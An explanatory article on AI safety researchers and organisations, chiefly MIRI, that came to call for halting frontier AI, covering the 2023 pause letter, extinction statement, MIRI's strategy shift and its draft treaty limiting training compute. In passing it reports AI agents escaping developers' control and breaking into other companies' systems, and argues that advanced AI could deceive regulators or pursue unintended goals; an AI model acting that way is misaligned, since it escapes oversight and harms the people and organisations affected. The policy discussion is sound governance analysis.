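# AI safety researchers and organizations that came to endorse halting frontier AI

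## What does it mean to call for a halt, and who did so before 2024?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. A few companies known as frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, do most of that work. Several of them have said that they want to build superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Whether anyone could control such a system depends largely on alignment, the technical problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Developers produce a model's behaviour through an automated training process rather than writing it line by line. The process adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and the resulting model can have tendencies that its developers did not choose.

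Many people who worried about AI safety responded by researching it, often inside the labs. From 2023 onwards, some of them said publicly that research was not enough and that governments should impose a halt, meaning a stop to the development of more capable AI with no set date for resuming. Many others have asked for milder measures, which are easily confused with a halt.

### The range of demands

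The demands differ in who would have to act, what would stop and what would let it start again. From weakest to strongest they run roughly like this:

| Demand | Who would have to act | What would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing | Governments, with help from the labs | Nothing for now | Nothing to end |
| Conditional pause | All the leading labs together | Frontier development at those labs | Terms the labs would have to settle beforehand |
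| Pause of fixed length | The labs, or governments if the labs refuse | Training of models above some threshold | The calendar |
| Prohibition until conditions are met | Governments | Development of a named kind of AI | Passing the stated tests |
| Open-ended global halt | Governments of every country able to build frontier AI | All development of more capable AI | A new political decision, with no date or test set in advance |

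Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development. In July 2026, more than 1,200 lab employees asked the US government to help build tools for pacing. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* correctly noted that they wanted neither a stop nor a pause.

A lab that offers a conditional pause promises to stop if the other leading labs credibly do the same. The protest group Stop The AI Race, which marches on AI companies in San Francisco, wants every chief executive to make that promise in public. By the group's account, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to it. Anthropic wrote in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* that it expects it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too. The company argued that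 a lab that stops alone mostly just changes who is in front. Stopping together is hard because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly continued could take the lead. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, who wrote the essay, added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but they left those questions open.

Antitrust law is also an obstacle, because competitors who agree to stop making something can look like a cartel. A contributor to Lawfare has argued that uncertainty about the law already discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Even a pause among companies might therefore need government approval.

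(In 2023 some writers used "conditional pause" for a different idea, a stop that begins when tests find dangerous abilities in a model. *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from that year, works this way. It cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that labs should pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That is a lot of agreement, but on a stop that might never come.)

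A pause of fixed length is simple to ask for because it needs no triggering event and nobody to judge whether a condition has been met. A conditional prohibition lasts until its conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on its safety and strong public support. The activist group PauseAI calls its own demand a pause, but in substance it is a conditional prohibition, because work on the most dangerous systems would wait until their builders could prove safety to independent evaluators. If they never did, the prohibition would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett had already worried in 2023 that this might happen with any pause. He saw a considerable chance that society would impose an indefinite ban in practice,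 whatever the people who first asked for a pause had intended.

The ranking is rough. The six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have covered any training run for a model more powerful than GPT-4. A prohibition on superintelligence ranks above the pause in duration and enforcement, but at first it might not cover current training runs, depending on where lawmakers decide that the development of superintelligence begins.

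The case for an open-ended halt rests on distrust of safety tests. *Pause For Thought*, an autumn 2023 essay surveying a debate among people worried about AI, describes the argument that if an advanced system could deceive its regulators, or were dangerous even inside the laboratory where they examined it, no approval process would help and the only safe course would be not to build it. The essay also acknowledges that countries outside the agreement could carry on. Training methods become more efficient and chips cheaper every year, so governments would have to restrict smaller and smaller computers. Given these difficulties, a total stop might delay such systems by a few decades.

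### Why the labels matter

Press reports often treat these demands as the same. In an article on the six-month request of March 2023, Fortune (2023) used "ban", "pause" and "moratorium" interchangeably. *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute that the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded, says he asked labs to "halt" training for at least six months. In October 2025, Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) used "ban" in its headline and gave the condition for lifting it in its opening sentence. "Ban" was a fair description, since the signatories had written "prohibition". But even supporters of a single text can disagree about what it asks for. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who backed the statement, said it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the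 usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

Anthropic's essay had a similar reception. Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing, which is different from calling for a slowdown or pause. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had advocated a pause, though only if labs in several countries stopped too, and the Lawfare contributor described the essay as closing with a call for a slowdown. Some coverage keeps the distinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, wrote that the lab employees wanted tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary".

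This matters most when someone counts supporters. ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, opens its case with a 2023 expert warning and features Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among its signatories. All three run companies building frontier AI, and the warning did not call for prohibiting anything. Confusion over terms also hampers debate among people who know the subject well. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate and favoured a regulatory form of pause, was surprised at "how misleading the terms being used were". He thought many opponents were attacking something that supporters had never proposed.

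### The pause letter of March 2023

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), popularized the word "pause" in this debate. FLI, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, addressed the letter to all AI labs and dated it 22 March 2023. It asked them to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" any training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model. FLI wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and it called for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check compliance.

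In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) stressed that the pause would stop very little. It said that research in general could continue, that products already on the market could stay there, and that only a very small number of developers had the means to do what the letter opposed. It suggested setting the limit by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, because most researchers considered it a good proxy for power. FLI answered the objection that other countries would catch up by saying that six months was too short for that. It also conceded that the governance measures it wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

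The letter called for a short pause, but its bolded principle was that developers should build powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. Taken literally, that principle prohibits building them until those conditions are met, so a person could sign the letter in support of either the pause or the prohibition.

By 5 May FLI had counted 27,565 signatures. The signatories included Bengio and Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the drafting, and Victoria Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar of DeepMind. Another was Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had long worked on alignment.

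For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two MIT students, wrote to 143 early signatories of the letter calling for a six-month pause, received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Almost none had signed with much hope that a pause would happen, and a large majority did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". They signed to get the attention of developers, regulators and the public, and because all of them thought that AI was moving too fast. The sample is small and self-selected, so the proportions deserve little weight, but the responses show that signing the letter did not necessarily mean wanting AI development stopped.

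### The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and ends by placing that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no request to any lab or government. Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, whereas the March pause letter had drawn few signatures from the leading labs. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also lists Geoffrey Hinton, another founder of modern deep learning, who had just left Google, and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed, and Fortune (2023) noted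 that Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, the most famous signatories of that letter, were missing too.

The statement was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, told Roose that he had not wanted "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", which would dilute the message. According to Mecklin (2023), the signatories stopped at 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat would look like or how to stop it.

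Some people, Bengio and Russell among them, signed both texts. A safety researcher could consistently refuse to sign in March and then sign in May, because the objections to the pause were mostly practical. *Pause For Thought* collects these objections. Labs probably needed more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, so the pause might stop nothing. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and labs could use the stored-up computing power to jump ahead when it ended. Researchers call this a compute overhang, and they feared it because gradual progress gives people a chance to find faults in weaker systems first. The most careful companies would also be the most likely to comply, and would lose ground to the rest.

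Timing was probably the most important objection for people who worked on alignment. They learn more from experiments on advanced models, so a pause is most useful just before dangerous systems arrive. The essay calls this a surgical pause. For example, if the West were about to build dangerous AI and China were two years behind, the West should stop for almost two years. On that view, a six-month pause in the spring of 2023 would have been a waste. The plan's weakness is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is.

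Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, declined to sign the March letter because he thought it asked for too little. In TIME that month, he argued for an indefinite worldwide shutdown of large training runs. By the autumn, the six-month pause had hardly any defenders. *Pause For Thought* describes a debate hosted by Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism. Every participant considered AI dangerous and many had signed the letter, but the organisers could not find one who would argue for the six-month pause.

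### Who counts as having come to endorse a halt

A person has "come to endorse" a halt if they have worked on AI or AI safety and have publicly moved from some other position to asking for development to stop. Prince Harry, who signed the 2025 statement, does not meet the first condition. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei do not meet the second, because warning about extinction or offering to stop if everyone else does is not the same as asking for a stop. Signing the pause letter is not enough on its own, given what Struckman and Kupiec heard from people who signed it. Hinton is an example of someone who moved. In May 2023 he signed a statement that proposed no remedy, and in October 2025 he signed one calling for a prohibition, though that is still short of an open-ended halt.

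Manheim's reading of the 2023 debate gives some reason to expect such moves, since he concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, which people can revise as evidence comes in, rather than values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed pausing, and most of those who expected it to go badly were open to evidence that particular systems were safe.

Before 2024, few people who had worked on alignment called for an open-ended stop. The clearest advocates among them were Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Rob Bensinger, who defended a total stop during the autumn debate. Holly Elmore had begun leading protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, but she was making the case to the public as an activist.

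## How did MIRI move from alignment research to campaigning for a halt?

Others at MIRI shared Yudkowsky and Bensinger's view. During 2023 the organisation adopted an international halt as its main objective, and it announced the change in January 2024. Its founders had set it up more than twenty years earlier with roughly the opposite aim.

### From building AI to aligning it

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 as the Singularity Institute. They wanted to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky dropped that assumption once he looked into what it would take to make an AI friendly, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment.

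MIRI's shift was gradual. The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists a draft called "Creating Friendly AI" as early as April 2001 and gives the purpose the institute declared in its US tax filings from 2000 to 2006: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". So for some years MIRI's staff officially aimed to build advanced AI even though they thought it could be very dangerous.

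From about 2006 to 2012, MIRI mostly built communities of people who might work on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival or long-term future. The best known is the rationality community. In 2013, MIRI made Agent Foundations its main work. This is mathematical research on idealized agents, including how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to statements it cannot yet prove. MIRI hoped such a theory would let people specify a trustworthy AI before anyone had to build one. In 2017, it shifted its priority to a set of alignment projects that involved much more engineering.

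In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He was judging only that push, not all the mathematical work since 2013. Both lines of work continued on a smaller scale. MIRI later said the cutbacks began in late 2020 and 2021, and its yearly spending fell from $7.7M in 2020 to $5.4M in 2022.

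MIRI's leaders spent 2021 and 2022 debating with others who worked on AI risk and looking for a better plan, but they did not find one. Late in 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that the situation looked "incredibly grim" and that hard work alone would not get humanity out of it.

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of this view came on 1 April 2022, in a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". He advised people to keep doing work that improved the odds of survival, even if those odds stayed tiny, and to find dignity in that. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but its forecast matched what Yudkowsky had been writing in earnest a few months earlier. MIRI had lost most of its hope in research and had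 not yet found another approach.

### The TIME article and a new audience

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Yudkowsky began speaking to a much wider public. He gave an interview to the podcast Bankless in February 2023, and TIME published his article in March under a headline that ended "We Need to Shut it All Down". His proposed shutdown made no exceptions for governments or their militaries. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training and lower the cap as methods became more efficient. They would also have to be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The airstrike proposal drew a lot of attention, and The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* lists it among the reasons Yudkowsky is one of the most controversial people in the AI debate.

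Harlan Stewart, who took over MIRI's newsletter, reported that the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to worried questions at a White House press briefing. People at MIRI were surprised by how sensibly non-specialists reacted when they first heard the argument. They took the extinction statement, published two months later, as a further sign that opinion was shifting.

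In October 2023 MIRI announced a change of leadership. Malo Bourgon, its chief operating officer, replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI also hired Lisa Thiergart to manage research and Gretta Duleba to manage communications. In December Bourgon was one of sixteen guests at a US Senate forum on doomsday risks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking each guest for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI leading to catastrophe. Bourgon wrote that nobody at MIRI would have predicted such interest at the start of the year.

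### The argument of the January 2024 strategy update

Bourgon explained the new strategy in an update in January 2024. He presented it as one more change in a history full of them, and wrote that MIRI should simply ditch any old belief or strategy that turned out to be wrong. His argument runs as follows:

1. AI smarter than humans may come soon. MIRI had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on when to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across a very wide range of tasks. Their median answer was nine years. Most said less than ten, and one outlier said 52.
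2. Building such AI in a hurry would very likely cause human extinction, because the technical understanding needed to align it is far beyond what anyone has.
3. Alignment research has made little progress relative to what is required, so it will very probably not succeed unless something buys it more time.
4. Governments could buy that time by agreeing to stop, and since ChatGPT they have seemed more open to the idea.
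5. An agreement remains unlikely, but every other plan MIRI knows of is even less likely to work.

MIRI therefore puts policy first. Communications come second because they support policy by bringing the case for a halt to people who can act on it. Research continues, but at a lower priority.

Soares and Yudkowsky were pessimistic about alignment by the end of 2021, but they did not campaign for a halt then because they thought an international agreement would be even harder to achieve than a technical solution. Bourgon wrote that, until recently, MIRI had placed much more hope in alignment. MIRI turned to campaigning after it came to think that governments might act. Its pessimism about alignment had also deepened a little, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected and made them think that dangerous AI might need few further breakthroughs.

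The evidence for the new premise was fairly thin. Page views, a question at a press briefing and a senator asking about p(doom) all show that people were willing to listen, but stopping an industry requires much more than that. Bourgon himself wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us". His argument was only that they were more likely to work than alignment research. Someone who gave alignment research a one in three chance of working could accept everything he said about governments and still put the money into research.

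MIRI wanted the stop to last until humanity's knowledge, and its justified confidence in that knowledge, had "drastically changed", and until people could keep the technology away from malicious or careless hands. In practice this is closer to an open-ended halt than to a prohibition until conditions are met, because MIRI did not propose a test, and Bourgon acknowledged that regulators might struggle to tell when it was safe to go on. To get around this difficulty, Soares had suggested that researchers could give up on building AGI from scratch and work instead on enhancing human intelligence or on whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). Success would be easier to recognise there, and the smarter people who resulted could then work on alignment. Both he and Yudkowsky thought that humanity should not attempt alignment at its present level of ability.

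MIRI still did not oppose superintelligence as such. Bourgon wrote that its leaders would consider it an enormous tragedy if humanity never built superintelligence.

In the same update, MIRI said that if governments would not agree to a moratorium, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. This is a much weaker demand, close to the pacing tools that lab employees asked for in 2026, though MIRI intended it for a full stop.

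In a footnote to the update, a colleague of Bourgon's disagreed with the overall decision, arguing that research was MIRI's real strength in the medium to long term. The colleague wanted more empirical work, particularly on safety standards, and thought persuading lab leaders and scientists was more promising than hoping for strong regulation within one to three years.

### "Shut it Down"

The update had been fairly measured in tone, but *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* (Duleba, 2024), published four months later, was much blunter. Under the heading "Shut it Down", Duleba wrote that the objective was to convince the major powers to end the development of frontier AI worldwide before it is too late. She kept the off switch as an interim request.

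Her main audience was policymakers and their staff. She also wanted to reach their advisers, especially those with a background in national security. The general public was another audience, because elected politicians care what voters want. She did not expect to convince most of the people officials recognise as AI experts, and did not think she needed to. She still cared about technical readers, partly because they were the ones who could hold MIRI to a high standard.

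Several people had told Duleba to be more diplomatic, but she refused. She feared that legislators would bargain any ordinary AI bill down to a compromise that prevented nothing. In her view, they would pass laws as strong as MIRI wanted only if they believed that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, and a softened message would not convince them. Duleba wrote that MIRI wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of policies that people consider acceptable to discuss, whereas political strategists often talk of shifting it.

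She also thought candour was rare. By her account, many people at more pragmatic organisations agreed with MIRI in private but gave a watered-down version in public. Outsiders cannot check this, and a campaigner would like it to be true, but it explains why MIRI saw room for a group that stated its full view publicly. A new recruit to the team made a similar point in *Communications in Hard Mode (My new job at MIRI)*, writing that MIRI's call for a halt that might last decades is not a bargaining position.

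MIRI (2024) also said that its communications team would leave protests, grass-roots organising and demonstrations of frightening AI abilities to others. Some staff went to protests on their own account. The team would not build demonstrations because by the time anyone could demonstrate the worst abilities, it would be too late. It also wanted to rely less on Yudkowsky, whose time and energy were already a bottleneck, and was looking for another spokesperson. The team planned a new website for beginners, a short book for general readers and a detailed online reference to go with the book.

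### What became of the researchers

MIRI kept employing researchers but changed what most of them worked on. In 2024 it set up a technical governance team, which began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett and planned to grow to between five and eight people by the end of that year. The team studies how regulation could work in practice, including whether governments could locate AI chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs. In 2025 it took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on AI, and it helped publish a draft treaty for an international halt when the book was released.

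MIRI's alignment research shrank until little was left. In a comment on the June 2024 newsletter, a reader asked for a postmortem on the Agent Foundations work, which suggests that at least some followers already considered it over. By December 2025, MIRI (2025) described what remained as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research". Some of it concerns corrigibility, the property of an AI that lets people correct it or switch it off. Max Harms, who works on corrigibility at MIRI, discussed it on the 80,000 Hours podcast in early 2026.

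The communications team had about seven full-time members at the end of 2025, counting Soares and Yudkowsky. In its March 2026 newsletter, MIRI (2026) announced that the team had grown from 5 people to 13. The starting figure of 5 probably excludes Soares and Yudkowsky.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published the short book that Duleba had planned on 16 September 2025. Its title abbreviates its thesis, which is that everyone on Earth will die if any group anywhere builds superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like the present understanding of AI. The claim would not cover a system built with a mature science of alignment, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that no such science is close. Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* that they compare the labs' work to alchemy,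 since the companies build software they do not understand.

A month before the book, Bensinger and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, published a free introduction to the same case on the forum LessWrong. They wrote it independently of the book, and Yudkowsky and Soares were among its authors. It rests on five claims:

- AI progress will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within about a year from never having beaten even the weakest professional to never losing to the strongest.
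- Superintelligence will very probably behave as if it had goals. A system that can carry out long and difficult projects has to keep steering towards an outcome when things go wrong.
- Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones. Training rewards good behaviour, and many different goals can produce good behaviour during training.
- A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal, because it would be better than humanity at getting what it wants, and most of what it might want would not require people to stay alive.
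- Governments can still prevent this if their policy is aggressive enough.

The first and last claims are easier to accept. Alignment researchers disagree mostly about how bad the goals would be and how much warning people would get.

The book entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists at number 7 for combined print and e-book nonfiction and number 8 for hardcover nonfiction. Yoshua Bengio and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke praised it on the jacket. Reviewers were sharply divided. According to MIRI, the book cost far more to produce and promote than it earned, and its authors had never expected it to make money.

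The book's effect on policy is harder to judge. MIRI says that several members of Congress told its staff the book had influenced their thinking. One of them, Brad Sherman, held up a copy during a hearing in January 2026 and referred to the book a month later when he announced domestic legislation on controlling AI. MIRI welcomed the bill as a sign of progress but noted that it was not the international agreement MIRI wanted.

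### Money

The change was also a financial risk. At the end of 2024 MIRI had about $16M in reserve, mostly from large gifts in 2020 and 2021, and it did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund a campaign. Alex Vermeer, who wrote that year's status report, thought the campaign might even be easier to fund because its case was simpler and less technical.

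In 2025 MIRI spent about $7.1M, which was within the range of its annual spending when it focused on research. Its median projection for 2026 was $8M, with more than $10M possible if it grew quickly. It planned to spend $3.2M on outreach, $2.6M on operations and $2.3M on research (the sum exceeds $8M because of rounding). The research figure includes most of MIRI's governance work, and only a small part pays for alignment.

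MIRI expected to finish 2025 with $10M in reserve but wanted $16M, enough for two years. So it ran its first fundraiser in six years to raise the remaining $6M by 31 December. It sought $4.4M from donors, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grant-maker, would match the first $1.6M.

The campaign raised just over $1.8M and secured the full matching grant. The $1.8M must exclude the match, because donors had to give at least $1.6M to unlock all of it. The total was therefore about $3.4M, a little over half of the target. Donors gave about two fifths of what MIRI had asked them for. Together with existing reserves, the total would cover about 20 months of projected spending, so MIRI was in no danger of closing.

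The result fits the earlier worry about old funders but doesn't prove it, because a group that has not asked for money in six years may have lost touch with its donors whatever its strategy. Some potential donors also wanted to know more about results. One commenter on MIRI's appeal asked why a rational funder should choose it over other organisations with the same concerns. By the summer of 2026 MIRI's funding had improved, and it told newsletter readers that "generous donations" would allow bigger and bolder plans, but did not give the amount there.

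### Campaigning in 2026

MIRI had promised in a hiring notice that 2026 would be a year of "ambitious experimentation" in communications. One of the first things to change was its attitude to protest. Two years earlier, its communications team had decided not to invest in demonstrations. Now Soares agreed to speak at Stop The AI Race's March protest in San Francisco, and several colleagues planned to join him. Its demand was a conditional pause, which is much weaker than what MIRI wants. MIRI later set up a web page where visitors can pledge to join a march in Washington, which will happen only if 100,000 others also pledge.

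That page calls for "an urgent, international pause on frontier AI development", whereas a few months earlier, in an op-ed in The Hill, MIRI had asked the US government to lead a global halt. The word "pause" probably doesn't signal a retreat, since in mid-2026 MIRI was still promoting a paper in which its governance team compared four ways for the world to handle advanced AI and found an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all of them except a halt.

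Soares, Yudkowsky and other researchers briefed Senator Bernie Sanders, who published a video of the meeting. On 30 April he hosted a livestreamed forum on the existential threat from AI, where he complained that the Senate had never seriously discussed the threat.

MIRI's most regular output now comes from AI StopWatch, a newsroom that part of its communications team launched in May 2026 after a month of closed testing. Mitch Howe explains its purpose in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse*. He had noticed that news stories about AI start from incompatible assumptions. In one article AI is about to take every job, and in another it is a useless fraud, sometimes on the same day in the same publication. To track this, he and his colleagues collected about 3,400 articles and videos over six months and had Anthropic's Claude identify up to four unstated assumptions in each, a method he admits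 is crude. He concluded that people without contacts in the industry cannot form a coherent picture from the news, and that people without one tend to stay quiet.

StopWatch therefore publishes two to five short pieces a day, seven days a week, with an evening digest and a podcast of 10 to 20 minutes. Howe wanted something he could recommend to his mother or his congressional representative. StopWatch also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers interested in those subjects will go on to read about extinction. The editors state their opinion openly in the tagline, "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction". Reletter's *AI StopWatch*, an entry in a newsletter directory, listed 196 issues by late November but did not show how many people read them.

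In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the book's first anniversary by giving away 1,000 e-books and reviewing a year in which AI agents had escaped their developers' control and broken into other companies' systems. MIRI's leaders then endorsed a policy statement by Aaron Scher of the governance team. In it, MIRI observed that the policy world had only recently become aware of a danger MIRI had been warning about for over two decades.

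In its next newsletter, out by early November and headed "Meeting the moment", MIRI declared that the global conversation on AI had begun. It cited Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, calls by chief executives and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown, and a series of incidents with rogue AI. Almost three years earlier, Bourgon had bet that governments and the public would become more receptive, and these events were better evidence for that than anything he could cite at the time. But the executives and employees had called for a possible slowdown rather than a halt, and no government had agreed to a halt.

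That month MIRI also began advertising, with a campaign called "Do Not Accept" that includes a short film for cinemas and outdoor advertisements in New York. Bourgon said that the public had never agreed to the risks of superintelligence and should have the chance to refuse them. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) supported the idea of a campaign but doubted that the film would persuade newcomers, because it never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone. Another user thought the film would work, since many people already distrust AI companies and have heard that AI might be deadly.

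## What would MIRI's proposed international halt require?

MIRI's proposed halt aims to stop AI from becoming more capable while letting people go on using the AI they already have. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team set out what governments would have to do in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles, with a commentary on each and a list of precedents, mostly from arms control. The team describes the treaty's numbers as best guesses, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the draft as one example of a possible agreement.

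### The coalition and the limits on training

The United States and China would start the coalition, because a halt in only one of them would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two stopped together but restrained nobody else, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Other countries could join, but at first only these two would sit on the Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council would act by consensus, so either country could block a decision. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and keep the rules up to date. In an emergency, its director-general could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

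Taiwan is an awkward case because it makes most of the world's AI chips but its political status is disputed. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets inspectors in.

The central rule limits training compute, measured in FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. The rules would be as follows:

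| Compute used | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

The upper limit would immediately restrict AI developers. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI explained in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that it chose a low number because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and because it expected developers to get more out of each unit of compute by the time any agreement took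 effect. The proposal sets a stricter limit on further training because many strong models are already public. Governments cannot recall these models, but Scher and colleagues think governments can stop people from greatly improving them.

### Finding and watching the chips

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Under the draft, anyone whose cluster has more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Owners would keep their property, and those who had to move a small cluster into a larger data centre could still use it remotely. Each government would have 120 days to find all such clusters and submit a register of them, and would have to update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's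 approval.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. That looks feasible because very few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them.

The 16-chip limit follows from the training limits. At a realistic speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Hobbyists could therefore work without interference, while a hidden cluster of the permitted size would be too slow for most forbidden runs. But small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to be monitoring data centres with more than 10,000 chips on the first day, with help from satellite images and power-use data, and those with more than 1,000 within ten days. They allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips, which conflicts with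 the 120 days in their own treaty text.

### A worked example

Suppose a company wants to train a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount DeepSeek used for V3. That is three times the upper limit in MIRI's proposal, which would prohibit the training run and require the company's government to prevent it. The run would take about five weeks on 1,000 H100s, but a secret attempt on 16 H100s would take six years.

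The company then cuts the run to a tenth of that size, 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes three and a half days on the same 1,000 chips. This is below the upper limit but 30 times the lower one. The chips must be in a declared facility. Before training starts, the company's government has to give the technical body the training code, access to the data and an estimate of the compute. Inspectors from the US and China check in person that the code uses only methods on an approved list, and both must give written permission. During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also test the finished model.

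The company could instead try to improve the original DeepSeek-V3. It would need the same permissions for any substantial run, and it could use at most 10²³ FLOP, about 3% of the original training compute.

### Which uses of AI would continue

General-purpose models would more or less stop improving, but most people who use AI would notice little at first. Companies could keep running models that existed when the agreement took effect, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, and factories could keep making chips to run them on. Work on specific applications, including self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would continue, and the technical body could let some of these projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision.

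The permission to keep running existing models depends on a judgement Scher and colleagues made in August 2025 that no model could obviously speed up work towards superintelligence just by running. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to police how people use models as well as how they train them, which is more intrusive. By July 2026, lab employees were already asking for tools to pace automated research, so an agreement signed now would probably need the more intrusive controls.

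### Research bans and inspections

The draft restricts research as well as compute, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same chips. It covers research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, methods for spreading training across many small sites, designs for more efficient AI chips, and advances in manufacturing them. A division of the technical body would classify this work as "controlled", which governments would have to monitor, or "prohibited", which nobody could carry out, fund, publish or teach.

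Enforcing the research restrictions would require keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, monitor where they were employed and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The main precedent is nuclear secrecy. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret by default, even when a private citizen comes up with it.

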